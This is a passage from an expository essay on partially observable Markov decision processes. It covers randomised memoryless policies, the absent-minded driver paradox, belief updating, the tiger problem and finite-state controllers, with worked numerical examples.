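An algorithm that ignores this can settle on a bad policy. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of each action from experience by working towards a solution of the Bellman equation. Singh and colleagues proved that if the agent explores with a fixed randomised policy and treats observations as states, the estimates still converge, but the limit depends on how the agent explored. Suppose it plays A 60% of the time while learning. The process then spends 60% of its time in state 2, where B is the good action, so B earns an average of 0.2 per step. The estimates settle at 2 for B and 1.6 for A. The agent then always plays B, which moves the process to state 1 and keeps it there, and the true value of that policy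 is −9.

*Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, by Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan, proposes a method that searches the randomised memoryless policies directly. The method estimates how well each action does under the current policy, shifts the probabilities a little towards the better actions, and repeats. It uses the long-run average reward and is guaranteed to reach only a local maximum. In the two-state process, the average reward is −(2p − 1)², which has a single peak at p = 1/2, so the method would arrive at the fair coin.

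### Why a coin helps an agent that forgets

An agent that remembers its whole history gains nothing by randomising, but the memoryless agent gets 0 instead of −9 if it tosses a coin at every step to choose between A and B. The fresh tosses let it act differently at different times on the same observation, which a deterministic memoryless policy cannot do. If it tosses the coin only once, before the first step, to choose between always playing A and always playing B, it still gets −9. A single toss at the start only averages the results of deterministic policies, so it never does better than the best of them.

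Game theorists know this effect from a puzzle in Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A driver in a bar plans the trip home by highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0, and the second leads home, with a payoff of 4. A driver who passes both ends up at a motel, with a payoff of 1. The two exits look the same, and the driver will not remember having passed the first.

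A driver who plans to exit gets 0, and one who plans to continue gets 1. Getting home requires continuing at one intersection and exiting at the other, which no deterministic plan can prescribe. If the driver continues with probability p at each intersection, they get home with probability p(1 − p) and reach the motel with probability p², so the expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

A fair coin gives 1.25. The maximum is at p = 2/3, where the driver expects 4/3.

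Piccione and Rubinstein use the puzzle to identify the kind of forgetting that makes a coin toss useful. They group the decision points that an agent cannot tell apart into an information set. An agent has perfect recall if any two points in the same set follow the same earlier information sets and the same actions taken there. An agent is absent-minded if a single run can pass through the same information set twice. The driver is absent-minded, and so is the memoryless agent in the two-state process, which is in its only information set at every step.

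They prove, following a 1957 result by the game theorist John Isbell, that randomising cannot beat the best deterministic plan unless the agent is absent-minded. Fix everything the agent does except at one information set, where it plays A with probability p. If no run visits that set more than once, the expected payoff has the form

p · g(A) + (1 − p) · g(B) + c,

where g(A), g(B) and c do not depend on p. This is a straight line in p, so the agent loses nothing by moving all the weight to the better action. It can do the same at every information set in turn until no randomness is left. When a run can visit the set twice, p multiplies itself, as it does in 4p − 3p² and in −9(2p − 1)². A curve of that kind can have its peak strictly between 0 and 1.

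Whether randomising helps an absent-minded agent depends on the payoffs. Piccione and Rubinstein show that for any problem with absent-mindedness, some payoffs make it help. They pick a run that takes different actions at two visits to the same information set, and give that run a payoff of 1 and every other run 0. No deterministic plan can produce that run, but a plan that randomises at each visit can produce it with positive probability.

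Imperfect recall without absent-mindedness has other consequences. Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice and has forgotten its first choice by the time it makes the second. It can toss one coin in advance to go left both times or right both times with equal probability, but if it tosses a separate coin at each choice, it will sometimes go left and then right. By Kuhn's theorem, an agent with perfect recall can reproduce any advance randomisation by randomising step by step. Thompson (1952) proved the converse in the RAND Corporation memorandum *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games*: without perfect recall, some advance randomisation has no step-by-step equivalent. This does not lower the best expected reward a single agent can achieve, because tossing a coin in advance never raises it.

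An agent that remembers everything also gains nothing from tossing a coin for some goals that are not sums of rewards. *Randomness for Free* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2010) proves that in a partially observable process, deterministic policies achieve goals such as visiting a certain state infinitely often with as high a probability as randomised ones. Randomising can help when there is an opponent. In one of the paper's games, the agent cannot tell two positions apart and needs a different action in each, while its opponent sees everything and chooses the position. The opponent can defeat any deterministic policy by always choosing the position where the agent's next action fails, however much the agent remembers. An agent that tosses a fair coin succeeds with probability 1/2 at each visit, and so eventually succeeds with probability 1.

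### The dispute over the driver

The driver puzzle became famous for what happens on the road. In the bar, the best plan is to exit with probability 1/3. Once at an intersection, the driver can reason again. Under this plan they reach the second intersection two-thirds as often as the first, so Piccione and Rubinstein give them a probability of 0.6 of being at the first. If the driver could now reset p for this intersection and any later one, the expected payoff would be

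0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p),

which is largest at p = 1/3. The driver set out to exit one time in three and now wants to exit two times in three, although they have learned nothing they did not expect to learn. The only exit probability that survives this kind of second thought is 5/9, and in the bar that plan is worth just 1.19.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. They argue that the driver controls only the action at the current intersection and must treat the choice at the other one as given. If the driver continues with probability 2/3 at the other intersection, exiting now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, argues instead that the conflict comes from the driver's beliefs. It arises,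 he argues, only under one of the two rival answers to the Sleeping Beauty problem, which asks what a person should believe on waking if they may have been awake before and forgotten it.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), a reply to their critics, Piccione and Rubinstein agree that the puzzle disappears under suitable assumptions, but they see nothing that requires the driver to make them. A driver who changes his mind at one intersection might reasonably expect to do the same at another that looks identical. The figure of 4/3 holds whichever side is right, because a policy's value is an expectation taken before the first step, when the driver is still in the bar.

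### What a clock cannot replace

In the two-state process, counting steps is as good as remembering everything. After the first step, the agent's plan determines the state, so the agent only needs to know whether the step number is odd or even. Counting steps is no longer enough when chance decides something that matters later.

Suppose an agent sees a sign that points left or right, each with probability ½. It then walks down a corridor of identical cells, where it can only move forward, and reaches a junction at step N. It earns 1 for turning the way the sign pointed and 0 for turning the other way. Bakker, in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory*, used a T-shaped maze to show that a recurrent neural network, which carries information between steps, can learn tasks in which the relevant events are far apart.

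When the agent reaches the junction, the clock reads N and the observation is "junction", whichever way the sign pointed. A time-dependent policy therefore turns left with the same probability q in both cases, and it succeeds with probability ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½ for every q. The agent has forgotten the sign, but it never makes the same decision twice, so Piccione and Rubinstein's result rules out any gain from randomising. The same is true of time-dependent policies in general, because the clock never shows the same time twice and a run therefore uses each entry in the policy's table at most once.

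A controller with one bit of memory stores the direction of the sign and always turns correctly, however long the corridor is. With N = 10 and γ = 0.9, its return is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, twice that of the agent with only a clock. An agent that remembers only its last k observations no longer has the sign in memory when it reaches the junction, unless k is greater than N.

It matters that the agent can only walk on. If it could wait for a step in front of the sign, its policy could be to wait once if the sign points left and set off at once if it points right. It would then reach the junction at step N + 1 or step N respectively, so it could tell the direction from the clock. With N = 10, this time-dependent policy is worth 0.33, nearly as much as the one-bit controller. The agent has stored the bit in its position, where a later observation can recover it.

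Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, turn this trick into a general method, which they compare to tying a string around a finger. They add bits to the environment that the agent can see, set and clear. Their simplest example is a cart that drives back and forth between a loading point and an unloading point but cannot see whether it is loaded. A deterministic memoryless policy fails because it always drives the same way at a given place, and the cart must cross each place between the two points in both directions. With one bit, the cart can set the bit at the unloading point, clear it at the loading point and drive in the direction the bit indicates.

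If setting or clearing a bit is a separate action, L memory bits add only about L actions, but each change uses up a step. If the agent can rewrite all its bits while it acts, it loses no time, but the number of actions grows by a factor of 2ᴸ. The agent itself can stay memoryless because the bits are part of what it observes, so a fixed rule from observations to actions can do whatever a controller with 2ᴸ memory states could do. Peshkin and colleagues point out that with enough bits, the best memoryless policy for the enlarged problem is optimal for the original one. One bit is enough for the corridor and the cart.

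## The belief: full observation regained over infinitely many states

An agent can always act on its whole history, but that history grows at every step. The corridor and the cart show that a single bit can sometimes work just as well. In general, the agent can replace its history with its belief, the probability distribution over hidden states given everything it has seen and done, and still act just as well. *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Monahan, 1982) borrows Howard's picture of a decision process as a frog jumping between lily pads and adds fog, so that the frog no longer knows which pad it is on but can work out how likely each pad is.

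### Predict and correct

The belief b(s) is the probability the agent gives to state s. After taking action a and receiving observation o, the agent computes its new belief in two steps.

It predicts where the process has gone. By the Markov property, the history affects the next state only through the current one, so the old belief is all the agent needs:

b⁻(s′) = Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s), summed over s.

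Then it corrects the prediction for what it has observed. Let O(s′, a, o) be the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. Bayes' rule gives

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) b⁻(s′) / P(o | b, a),

where P(o | b, a) = Σ O(s′, a, o) b⁻(s′) is the overall probability of o. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

After one period, the operator predicts that the machine is good with probability 2/3, and a "good" report raises this to 6/7. The prediction for the next period is 4/7, and a "bad" report lowers it to 4/13, which rounds to the 0.31 given for this sequence of reports.

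For a longer run, take a radio channel that is either free or busy and swaps from one to the other with probability 0.1 per step. After each step, a sensor reports "free" or "busy" and is right 80% of the time. Let b be the probability that the channel is free. The prediction is p = 0.9b + 0.1(1 − b) = 0.1 + 0.8b, and a "free" reading corrects it to

0.8p / (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)).

If the agent starts at ½ and the sensor reports "free" every time, the belief develops as follows.

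| Reading | Predicted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.740 | 0.919 |
| 3 | 0.835 | 0.953 |
| 4 | 0.862 | 0.962 |
| 5 | 0.869 | 0.964 |

Under repeated "free" readings, the belief b approaches (19 + √745)/48, about 0.9645, but never reaches it. The update is an increasing function of b, and this limit is the only belief that a "free" reading leaves unchanged. A belief below it therefore moves up and stays below it, so no value repeats. The limit is below 1 because the channel may have swapped since the last reading. After four "free" readings, a single "busy" reading lowers the belief from 0.962 to 0.62.

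The order of the readings matters too. "Free" then "busy" gives 37/89, about 0.42, while "busy" then "free" gives 52/89, about 0.58. In fact no two sequences of readings lead to the same belief. If the belief is the fraction p/q, the update turns it into

(32p + 4q)/(24p + 13q) after "free" and (8p + q)/(37q − 24p) after "busy".

The first reading changes the belief from ½ to 4/5 or 1/5, and from then on the denominator stays odd. The numerator is even after "free" and odd after "busy". Anyone who has the exact fraction can therefore identify the latest reading, undo the update, and work back to the start. After ten readings there are 1,024 possible sequences and 1,024 possible beliefs. The belief is one number between 0 and 1, but writing it down takes more digits as time goes on: 4/5, 148/161, 1076/1129. Other processes produce far fewer beliefs. In the two-state process where the agent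 should alternate between A and B, any action reveals the state, so an agent that starts at ½ only ever holds three beliefs.

### Why the belief is enough

Control theorists established in the 1960s that an agent can act on its belief alone. Later authors usually credit Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965), and Monahan adds that Striebel proved the result for a wide class of control problems at about the same time. Statisticians call a summary like the belief a sufficient statistic, because the rest of the data adds nothing to it for the purpose at hand.

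If two histories lead to the same belief b, any plan for what to do next has the same expected value after both, even if its actions depend on later observations. The plan's first action a has expected reward Σ b(s)R(s, a) after either history. Each observation o then has probability P(o | b, a) after either history and leads to the same new belief, so the same reasoning applies at every later step. If a policy continues differently after the two histories, the agent can therefore use the better continuation after both.

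When the state is hidden, a copy of a policy that reads only the time and the latest observation can fail, because the original's actions may be correlated with the state. A copy that reads the belief avoids this problem. Among all histories that share a belief b, the hidden state has distribution b, whatever the original policy does after each history, so the action is independent of the state given the belief. For example, suppose an operator repairs an unseen machine at step 2 because it was worn at step 1. The operator's belief at step 2 differs depending on whether the machine was worn or good at step 1, so the copy can act differently in the two cases.

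The agent has to compute the belief from its actions as well as its observations. Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, point out that the state distribution conditioned on both doesn't depend on the policy that chose the actions, whereas the distribution conditioned only on the observations does. If the agent sees its rewards, they count as observations, since they may reveal the state. The agent also needs the right model, because wrong transition or sensor probabilities produce an incorrect belief.

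Whether the belief is sufficient also depends on the goal. In the argument above, the agent maximizes the expected sum of its rewards, so the reward it has already collected doesn't affect what it should do next. An agent that wants its total to hit a target exactly must also keep track of the reward it has collected, even when it sees the state.

### The process over beliefs

The belief changes at random, with odds that depend only on the current belief and the action, so it is itself the state of a decision process. The actions are those of the original process. The reward for taking action a at belief b is

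ρ(b, a) = Σ b(s)R(s, a),

and the process moves to the updated belief bᵃᵒ with probability P(o | b, a). The agent always knows its own belief, so this new process is fully observable. Kaelbling and colleagues remark that the reward looks odd, as if the agent earned something merely for thinking it was in a good state. It earns nothing extra by wishful thinking, because the update fixes its belief, and a correct belief gives the true odds of being in each state.

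The Bellman equation for this process is

W(b) = maxₐ [ρ(b, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) W(bᵃᵒ)],

with the sum over observations. The contraction proof carries over to this infinite set of states, and the continuum causes no technical difficulty, since each action leads to at most one new belief per observation and the sum is finite. The equation therefore has exactly one bounded solution, and an agent that takes a maximising action at every belief does as well as any agent using its full history. Under discounting, every finite partially observable process has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary over beliefs. The same policy is optimal from every starting belief.

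So the agent's optimal policy can still be stationary when the state is hidden, but it must be defined on a larger domain. The policy is a table with two rows if the operator sees the machine's state, but otherwise it has to specify an action for every belief between 0 and 1. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, uses the term "exact reduction" for a theorem that carries values and optimal policies from one model over to a different one, and notes that such a reduction has a drawback. Here the drawback is that the new model has a continuum of states.

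Some policies over a continuum of beliefs still have a short description. Suppose the radio agent can either transmit, which earns 1 on a free channel and loses 2 on a busy one, or wait, which earns 0. It never learns whether a transmission got through. Its actions affect neither the channel nor the readings, so it only has to compare immediate rewards. Transmitting has expected reward b − 2(1 − b) = 3b − 2, so the optimal policy is to transmit when b is at least 2/3.

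When an agent can buy information, the rule is often more complicated. Monahan recounts a result by Ross about a two-state machine whose operator can do nothing, pay for a perfect inspection, or repair. As the probability that the machine is bad rises from 0 to 1, the best action changes over at most four intervals: do nothing, inspect, do nothing again, repair. In a stopping problem that Monahan studied, an agent can stop and collect the current reward, test whether it is good, or wait for the next one. If the test is unreliable, the best action can change from wait to test, wait, test, wait, and finally stop as the probability that the reward is good rises. The boundaries between actions are points on a line when there are two hidden states, because the belief is then a single number. With more states, they are surfaces in a space with one dimension fewer than the number of states.

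### Conditional plans and straight lines

With a fixed number of steps left, the agent can choose among finitely many plans, and this gives the value function a simple shape. A conditional plan for n steps consists of a first action and, for each observation that may follow, a conditional plan for the remaining n − 1 steps. Kaelbling and colleagues call it a policy tree. If the hidden state is s, a plan π with first action a is worth

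α(s) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) O(s′, a, o) αₒ(s′),

where the sum runs over s′ and o, and αₒ gives the values of the plan that follows observation o. The agent does not know s, so to the agent the plan is worth Σ b(s)α(s). For a given plan, the numbers α(s) are fixed, so its value is a linear function of the belief. The best value with n steps left is the maximum of these functions. For two hidden states, it is the upper edge of a set of straight lines, made up of finitely many straight pieces and never bending downwards. Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, proved that the value function is always piecewise linear and convex in this way, and outlined an algorithm that uses the fact to compute optimal policies.

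The best-known example is the tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues. An agent stands before two doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, opening the other gives 10, and listening gives −1. When the agent listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door. Let b be the probability that the tiger is on the left.

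With one step left, the agent has three plans. Opening the left door is worth 10 − 110b, opening the right door is worth 110b − 100, and listening is worth −1. Listening is worth the same as opening the left door at b = 0.1 and the same as opening the right door at b = 0.9, so the agent should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure that it is the safe one.

With two steps left there are 27 plans, and only five of them are needed. All five begin by listening.

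| After hearing left | After hearing right | Value, tiger left | Value, tiger right | Best for b between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open left | open left | −101 | 9 | 0 and 0.02 |
| listen | open left | −16.85 | 7.35 | 0.02 and 0.39 |
| listen | listen | −2 | −2 | 0.39 and 0.61 |
| open right | listen | 7.35 | −16.85 | 0.61 and 0.98 |
| open right | open right | 9 | −101 | 0.98 and 1 |

The obvious plan, to listen once and open the door on the quieter side, is missing. It is worth −7.5 wherever the tiger is, because an agent that starts with a belief of ½ is only 85% sure of the tiger's location after hearing it once. An undecided agent with two steps left therefore listens twice and loses 2. With three steps left, it can listen twice and open a door if both sounds came from the same side, for an expected 2.72. If the sounds disagree, its belief returns to ½. Their order doesn't matter, unlike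 in the radio channel, because the tiger stays put while the agent listens.

Once the agent has picked the best plan for its current belief, it can follow the plan to the end without updating the belief again.

The number of plans grows quickly with the number of steps. A plan for n steps has one decision point at the start, one for each possible first observation, one for each possible sequence of two observations, and so on. With |O| observations, that is (|O|ⁿ − 1)/(|O| − 1) decision points, and the agent chooses among |A| actions at each. The tiger problem has 27 plans with two steps left, 2,187 with three, about 14 million with four and more than 600 trillion with five. The number grows more slowly at first for the radio channel, which has two actions and two readings.

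| Steps left | Decision points per plan | Plans | Plans that are best somewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 5 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | 7 |
| 5 | 31 | 2,147,483,648 | 8 |

Most plans are not best at any belief, so the agent can discard them. It also never needs a discarded plan as part of a longer one, because after any observation some kept plan is at least as good. In the tiger problem, this leaves 3 × 5² = 75 candidates with three steps left instead of 2,187. Kaelbling and colleagues say that every plan could in principle be best at some belief, though this seems to be rare. Even so, the number of surviving plans can keep growing with the horizon.

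### The infinite horizon

With n steps left, the best value differs from the infinite-horizon value W by at most γⁿM/(1 − γ), where M bounds the size of a single reward. This bound is the same for every belief, so the finite-horizon value functions converge uniformly to W. W is convex because it is a limit of convex functions. *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (2020) uses the same argument, without discounting, for the largest probability of reaching a given set of states.

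The convexity can also be shown directly. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the process starts from belief b₁ or b₂. An agent that hears the result can expect the average of W(b₁) and W(b₂). An agent that doesn't hear it holds the belief halfway between b₁ and b₂ and can't expect more than that average, since the informed agent could always ignore the result. W therefore never rises above the straight line between two of its points.

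The number of pieces need not stay finite, as Kaelbling and colleagues note, and the radio channel shows how it can grow without end. Its Bellman equation is

W(b) = max(0, 3b − 2) + γ [P("free") W(b_free) + P("busy") W(b_busy)],

where b_free and b_busy are the beliefs after each reading. The first term bends at 2/3, where the agent switches from waiting to transmitting. The other terms bend at every belief that some reading would carry to a bend of W. So W also bends at 7/24, because a "free" reading leads from there to 2/3, and at 71/72, because a "busy" reading does. It bends at 47/72, since a "busy" reading leads from there to 7/24, and so on backwards. The bends cannot cancel out, because all the terms are convex.

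This chain of bends never stops, because the agent can reach any belief between 0.0355 and 0.9645 in one update from another belief in that range. The belief approaches these two limits under endless "busy" and endless "free" readings, respectively. The chain also never returns to an earlier bend. The bends going back from 2/3 are 7/24, 47/72, 323/1176 and 2155/3432. Each step back multiplies the denominator by at least 8.6, and reducing the fraction to lowest terms then divides the denominator by at most 5, so the denominators keep growing. W therefore has infinitely many pieces, although the policy that achieves it has a single threshold.

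For the discounted tiger problem, by contrast, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the number of pieces stops growing. With 56 or more steps left, the plans that are best for at least one belief keep the same structure from one step to the next, and the infinite-horizon value function has finitely many pieces. Sondik's *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon* (1978) gives a condition under which this happens.

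## What it means to represent a policy finitely

The optimal policy for the radio channel is to update the belief after each reading and transmit whenever the belief is at least 2/3. A short program can follow this rule forever, so the policy has a finite description. However, the program needs more and more memory as it runs. Every sequence of readings leads to a different belief, so storing the belief exactly after n readings takes at least n bits, which is the length of a plain list of the readings. Storing it as a numerator and a denominator can take up to about ten bits per reading, because each update can make the denominator 37 times larger.

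A policy can also be finite in a stricter sense, if a machine with a fixed amount of memory can carry it out forever. Such a policy always has a finite description, namely the table of the machine's rules. The converse fails, because a short program may have to store numbers that grow without limit. Even if storing the exact belief takes ever more memory, this doesn't prove that a particular policy needs unlimited memory, because another program might store much less and still choose the right actions.

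### Finite-state controllers

The standard model of a policy that runs in fixed memory is the finite-state controller. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Amato and colleagues, 2014) defines it by a finite set of memory states and two rules. In memory state m, the controller takes action a with probability ψ(m, a). If observation o follows, it moves to memory state m′ with probability η(m, a, o, m′). In a deterministic controller these probabilities are all 0 or 1, so each memory state has one action and, for each observation, one successor. An agent running a controller has to remember only its current memory state and never computes a belief.

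The value of a controller follows from a set of linear equations. Let V(s, m) be the expected discounted reward when the hidden state is s and the memory state is m. Then

V(s, m) = Σ ψ(m, a) [R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) O(s′, a, o) η(m, a, o, m′) V(s′, m′)],

where the outer sum runs over actions a and the inner one over s′, o and m′. There is one equation for each pair of hidden state and memory state. Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies*, point out that these pairs form a Markov chain, since the odds of the next pair depend only on the current one. With γ below 1, the equations therefore have exactly one solution.

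The agent does not see s, so with belief b, its expected value from starting in memory state m is Σ b(s)V(s, m). This is linear in the belief, like the value of a conditional plan. The agent picks the best memory state for its starting belief and then follows the table. A controller's value function is therefore the upper edge of finitely many straight lines (or planes, with more hidden states), at most one for each memory state. Bernstein and colleagues add that an agent can hold the same belief at two different times but be in different memory states.

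Choosing the best controller of a given size is a problem of acting without memory. Meuleau and colleagues describe the agent as acting in an enlarged process whose state is the pair (s, m), where s is the state of the original process and m is the memory state. The agent sees m but not s. Randomising can therefore help when there are too few memory states. In the two-state process where the agent should alternate between A and B, a controller with one memory state benefits from flipping a fair coin. A controller with two memory states, one for each action, can alternate without randomising.

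An optimal controller never needs randomisation. Suppose a randomised controller is optimal from some starting belief. After any history that can occur, every action it might take must be optimal, because any worse choice would lower its expected value. Replacing each random choice in its table with one of the outcomes that had positive probability gives a deterministic controller with no more memory states. It only does what the original might have done, so it is optimal too.

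### The tiger problem in five memory states

In the tiger problem, each sound multiplies or divides the odds on the tiger's location by 17/3, the ratio of 0.85 to 0.15. If both locations start out equally likely, the belief depends only on the lead, which is how many more times the agent has heard the tiger on one side than the other. A lead of one gives a probability of 0.85 that the tiger is on that side, a lead of two 0.970, and a lead of three 0.995. An agent that kept listening could reach infinitely many beliefs.

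The optimal policy stops listening long before that. Kaelbling and colleagues found that the agent should listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than the other, then open the opposite door. Opening a door moves the tiger at random and returns the belief to ½, so the agent holds only five different beliefs, and a controller needs five memory states.

Kaelbling and colleagues give no discount factor for this result, but it must be well below the common choice of 0.95, because their value functions settle to about fifteen decimal places within 105 steps. At 0.95 they would still be changing by about 0.005 per step. Hahsler and Cassandra (2025) use 0.75 and get the same five-state controller in *Pomdp*, a paper on a software package for such problems.

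| Lead | Action | After hearing left | After hearing right | Value, tiger left | Value, tiger right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | listen | left by one | right by one | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| left by one | listen | left by two | none | 6.52 | −10.85 |
| right by one | listen | none | right by two | −10.85 | 6.52 |
| left by two | open right | none | none | 11.45 | −98.55 |
| right by two | open left | none | none | −98.55 | 11.45 |

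The ten values solve the ten linear equations, but a shortcut gives the value v of an even start. The agent always listens twice. The two sounds agree with probability 0.745, and the agent then opens a door. It is right with overall probability 0.7225 and wrong with probability 0.0225, so the expected reward from the door is 7.225 − 2.25 = 4.975. If the sounds disagree, the agent is back where it started. Hence

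v = −1 − γ + γ²(4.975 + 0.745γv + 0.255v),

which gives 1.93 for γ = 0.75. The same controller is also optimal for γ = 0.95, where an even start is worth 19.4.

The size of the controller depends on the problem's numerical values, such as how accurately the agent hears, as well as on the number of states, actions and observations. Kaelbling and colleagues report that if the agent hears the tiger on the correct side only 65% of the time, it should open a door only after hearing the tiger five more times on one side than on the other. This requires a controller with nine states for listening and two for opening the doors. They know of no bound on the size of an optimal controller in terms of the size of the problem.

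Opening a door always leads to an even belief, which is the worst one to hold. Listening has a reward of −1 and leads to a belief at least as good, so the agent should never open a door whose expected reward is below −1. It must therefore be at least 90% sure which door is safe before opening one. If it hears correctly 51% of the time, that requires a lead of at least 55. Its controller then needs more than a hundred memory states, although the problem still has two hidden states, three actions and two observations.

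### From no memory to unbounded memory

Finite-state controllers include all memoryless policies. Meuleau and colleagues describe a memoryless policy as a controller with one memory state per observation, in which a given observation always leads to the same memory state. Policies with finite recall, which depend only on the actions and observations of the last k steps, fall between memoryless policies and general finite-state controllers. A controller can carry out such a policy with one memory state for each possible sequence of k steps. With two actions and two observations, this construction uses more than a million memory states when k is ten.

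Remembering one step is better than having no memory. In the two-state process, an agent that remembers only its last action can always switch to the other action, which no memoryless policy can do.

The tiger problem separates finite recall from finite memory. Suppose an agent with an even start hears left, right, left, right, right. Its lead is now one on the right, so it should listen again. If it had heard one more "right" before those five sounds, its lead would be two on the right, and it should open the left door. The last five steps are the same in both histories. Lengthening the shared part with more left-right pairs makes the histories agree over the last k steps for any k, so no policy with finite recall is optimal, while five memory states are enough. The corridor with the sign also separates the two. Meuleau and colleagues say that a finite controller can remember events arbitrarily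 far in the past and is limited only in how many it can remember.

Some policies need a program whose memory can grow. Suppose the radio channel never switches, and the agent starts with a belief of ½ that it is free. Each "free" reading multiplies the odds that the channel is free by 4, and each "busy" reading divides them by 4. The belief is therefore at least 2/3 exactly when "free" readings outnumber "busy" ones, so the agent should transmit then and wait otherwise. A program can do this with one counter, which takes about 20 bits for a million readings.

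No finite-state controller can act optimally here. A deterministic controller with N memory states can receive anywhere from 0 to N "busy" readings, which gives N + 1 cases, so for some i < j it is in the same memory state after i readings as after j. If i + 1 "free" readings follow, the agent should transmit in the first case, where "free" is ahead by one, and wait in the second, where it is not ahead. The controller does the same thing in both, so it is wrong in one of them. Randomising would not help, because an optimal randomised controller could be turned into an optimal deterministic one.

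Kaelbling and colleagues note that optimal behaviour can require counting in simple examples with two hidden states. They suspect that other problems need richer memory, perhaps even that of a Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer. On this view, an infinite-horizon plan is, in the limit, a program.

Most policies have no finite description, even as a program, because there are countably many programs but uncountably many policies. In a blind process with two actions, for example, every infinite sequence of actions is a policy, but programs can generate only countably many of them.

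### When an optimal policy fits

The easiest case is an optimal policy that visits only finitely many beliefs, because the controller can have one memory state for each. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman give a small example in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, with four cells in a row, numbered 0 to 3. The agent moves left or right and sees only whether it is at the goal, cell 2. Any action at the goal moves it at random to one of the other three cells. The optimal policy is then to go right, right and left, ending the sequence as soon as the goal appears. If the goal has not appeared after one move, the agent is equally likely to be in cell 1 or cell 3, and after two moves it must be in cell 3. The agent has four beliefs in all, but the controller needs only three memory states because any action will do at the goal.

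The number of beliefs can also be much larger than the number of memory states. Cassandra and colleagues describe a 4 × 4 grid in which every cell looks the same except the goal in the bottom right corner. The optimal policy alternates between moving down and right until the goal appears. This takes only two memory states, although the agent has a different belief each time it returns to the "down" state.

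Whether beliefs can share a memory state depends in general on how a policy divides them up. In *Optimal Control for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes over an Infinite Horizon*, Sawaki and Ichikawa (1978) call a policy simple if it divides the beliefs into finitely many regions, each with flat boundaries and a single action. The threshold policy for the radio channel is simple, with one region on each side of 2/3. A policy that takes one action if the probability is rational and another if it is irrational is stationary and easy to state but not simple, because every belief lies on a boundary.

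A simple policy has a finite description, but the agent may still need unlimited memory to know which region its belief is in. Suppose the agent using the radio channel remembers only that its belief is below 2/3. To know whether a "free" reading takes its belief to 2/3 or above, it must also remember which side of 7/24 the belief was on. Knowing that requires another such distinction, and so on through the infinitely many points where the value function bends, each of which splits a region further.

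For some policies, the splitting ends after finitely many splits. Each observation then maps every region into a single region, so the agent can use the regions as memory states. Such a policy is called finitely transient. Sondik introduced the class in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon*. In the same year, Sawaki and Ichikawa, writing in the journal of Japan's operations research society, found much of Sondik's account unclear and defined the class in terms of regions that stop splitting. They showed that the value function of a finitely transient policy is linear on each region and that its values solve a finite set of linear equations. The partially observable process then reduces to an ordinary Markov chain with finitely many states.

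In the tiger problem with γ = 0.75, the agent should open the right door once its belief that the tiger is on the left reaches about 0.947. Hearing "left" moves a belief of 0.761 to that boundary, 0.359 to 0.761, and 0.090 to 0.359, so these three beliefs are boundaries too. By symmetry, so are 0.053, 0.239, 0.641 and 0.910. Working back another step gives no new boundaries, because hearing "right" only moves beliefs from one of these points to another. The eight boundaries divide the beliefs into nine regions, so a controller with nine memory states is optimal from every starting belief.

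An agent that starts out thinking the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door uses only five of the nine controller states. The other four matter only until the agent opens its first door, as Kaelbling and colleagues observe of the larger controller they found. Hahsler and Cassandra's approximate solver returns only the five. An agent that starts out 74% sure of the tiger's location has an expected reward of about 2.00 with the five-state controller and 2.29 with the nine-state one.

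Sawaki and Ichikawa offer a second test, which they say is equivalent to their definition. It requires that no belief can reach a boundary of the policy in exactly n steps once n exceeds some number k. The tiger problem shows that this test is too strict. A belief of 0.761 reaches the boundary at 0.947 after one "left", but the agent can first hear any number of right-left pairs, each of which takes the belief to 0.359 and back. The boundary can therefore be reached after arbitrarily many steps. The regions still stop splitting, because the boundaries repeat, and that is enough for a finite controller.

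### Hansen's policy iteration

One way to search for such a controller is Sondik's policy iteration, which repeatedly evaluates and improves a policy. It stores the policy as a list of regions and their actions, but nobody knows how to compute a policy's value directly from that form. In every round it therefore converts the regions into an equivalent or nearly equivalent controller, evaluates that and converts back. Hansen, in *An Improved Policy Iteration Algorithm for Partially Observable MDPs*, reports that this was too complicated for practical use and replaces it with an algorithm that works on a controller throughout.

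The algorithm begins each round by solving the controller's linear equations, which gives one line for each memory state. It then applies the Bellman operator once to the resulting value function. Each line in the new function comes from an action and a choice of existing memory state for each observation, so it describes a candidate memory state. The algorithm compares these candidates with the current controller.

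- If a candidate has the same action and successors as an existing memory state, that state stays as it is.
- If a candidate is at least as good as an existing memory state whatever the hidden state, it replaces that state's action and successors.
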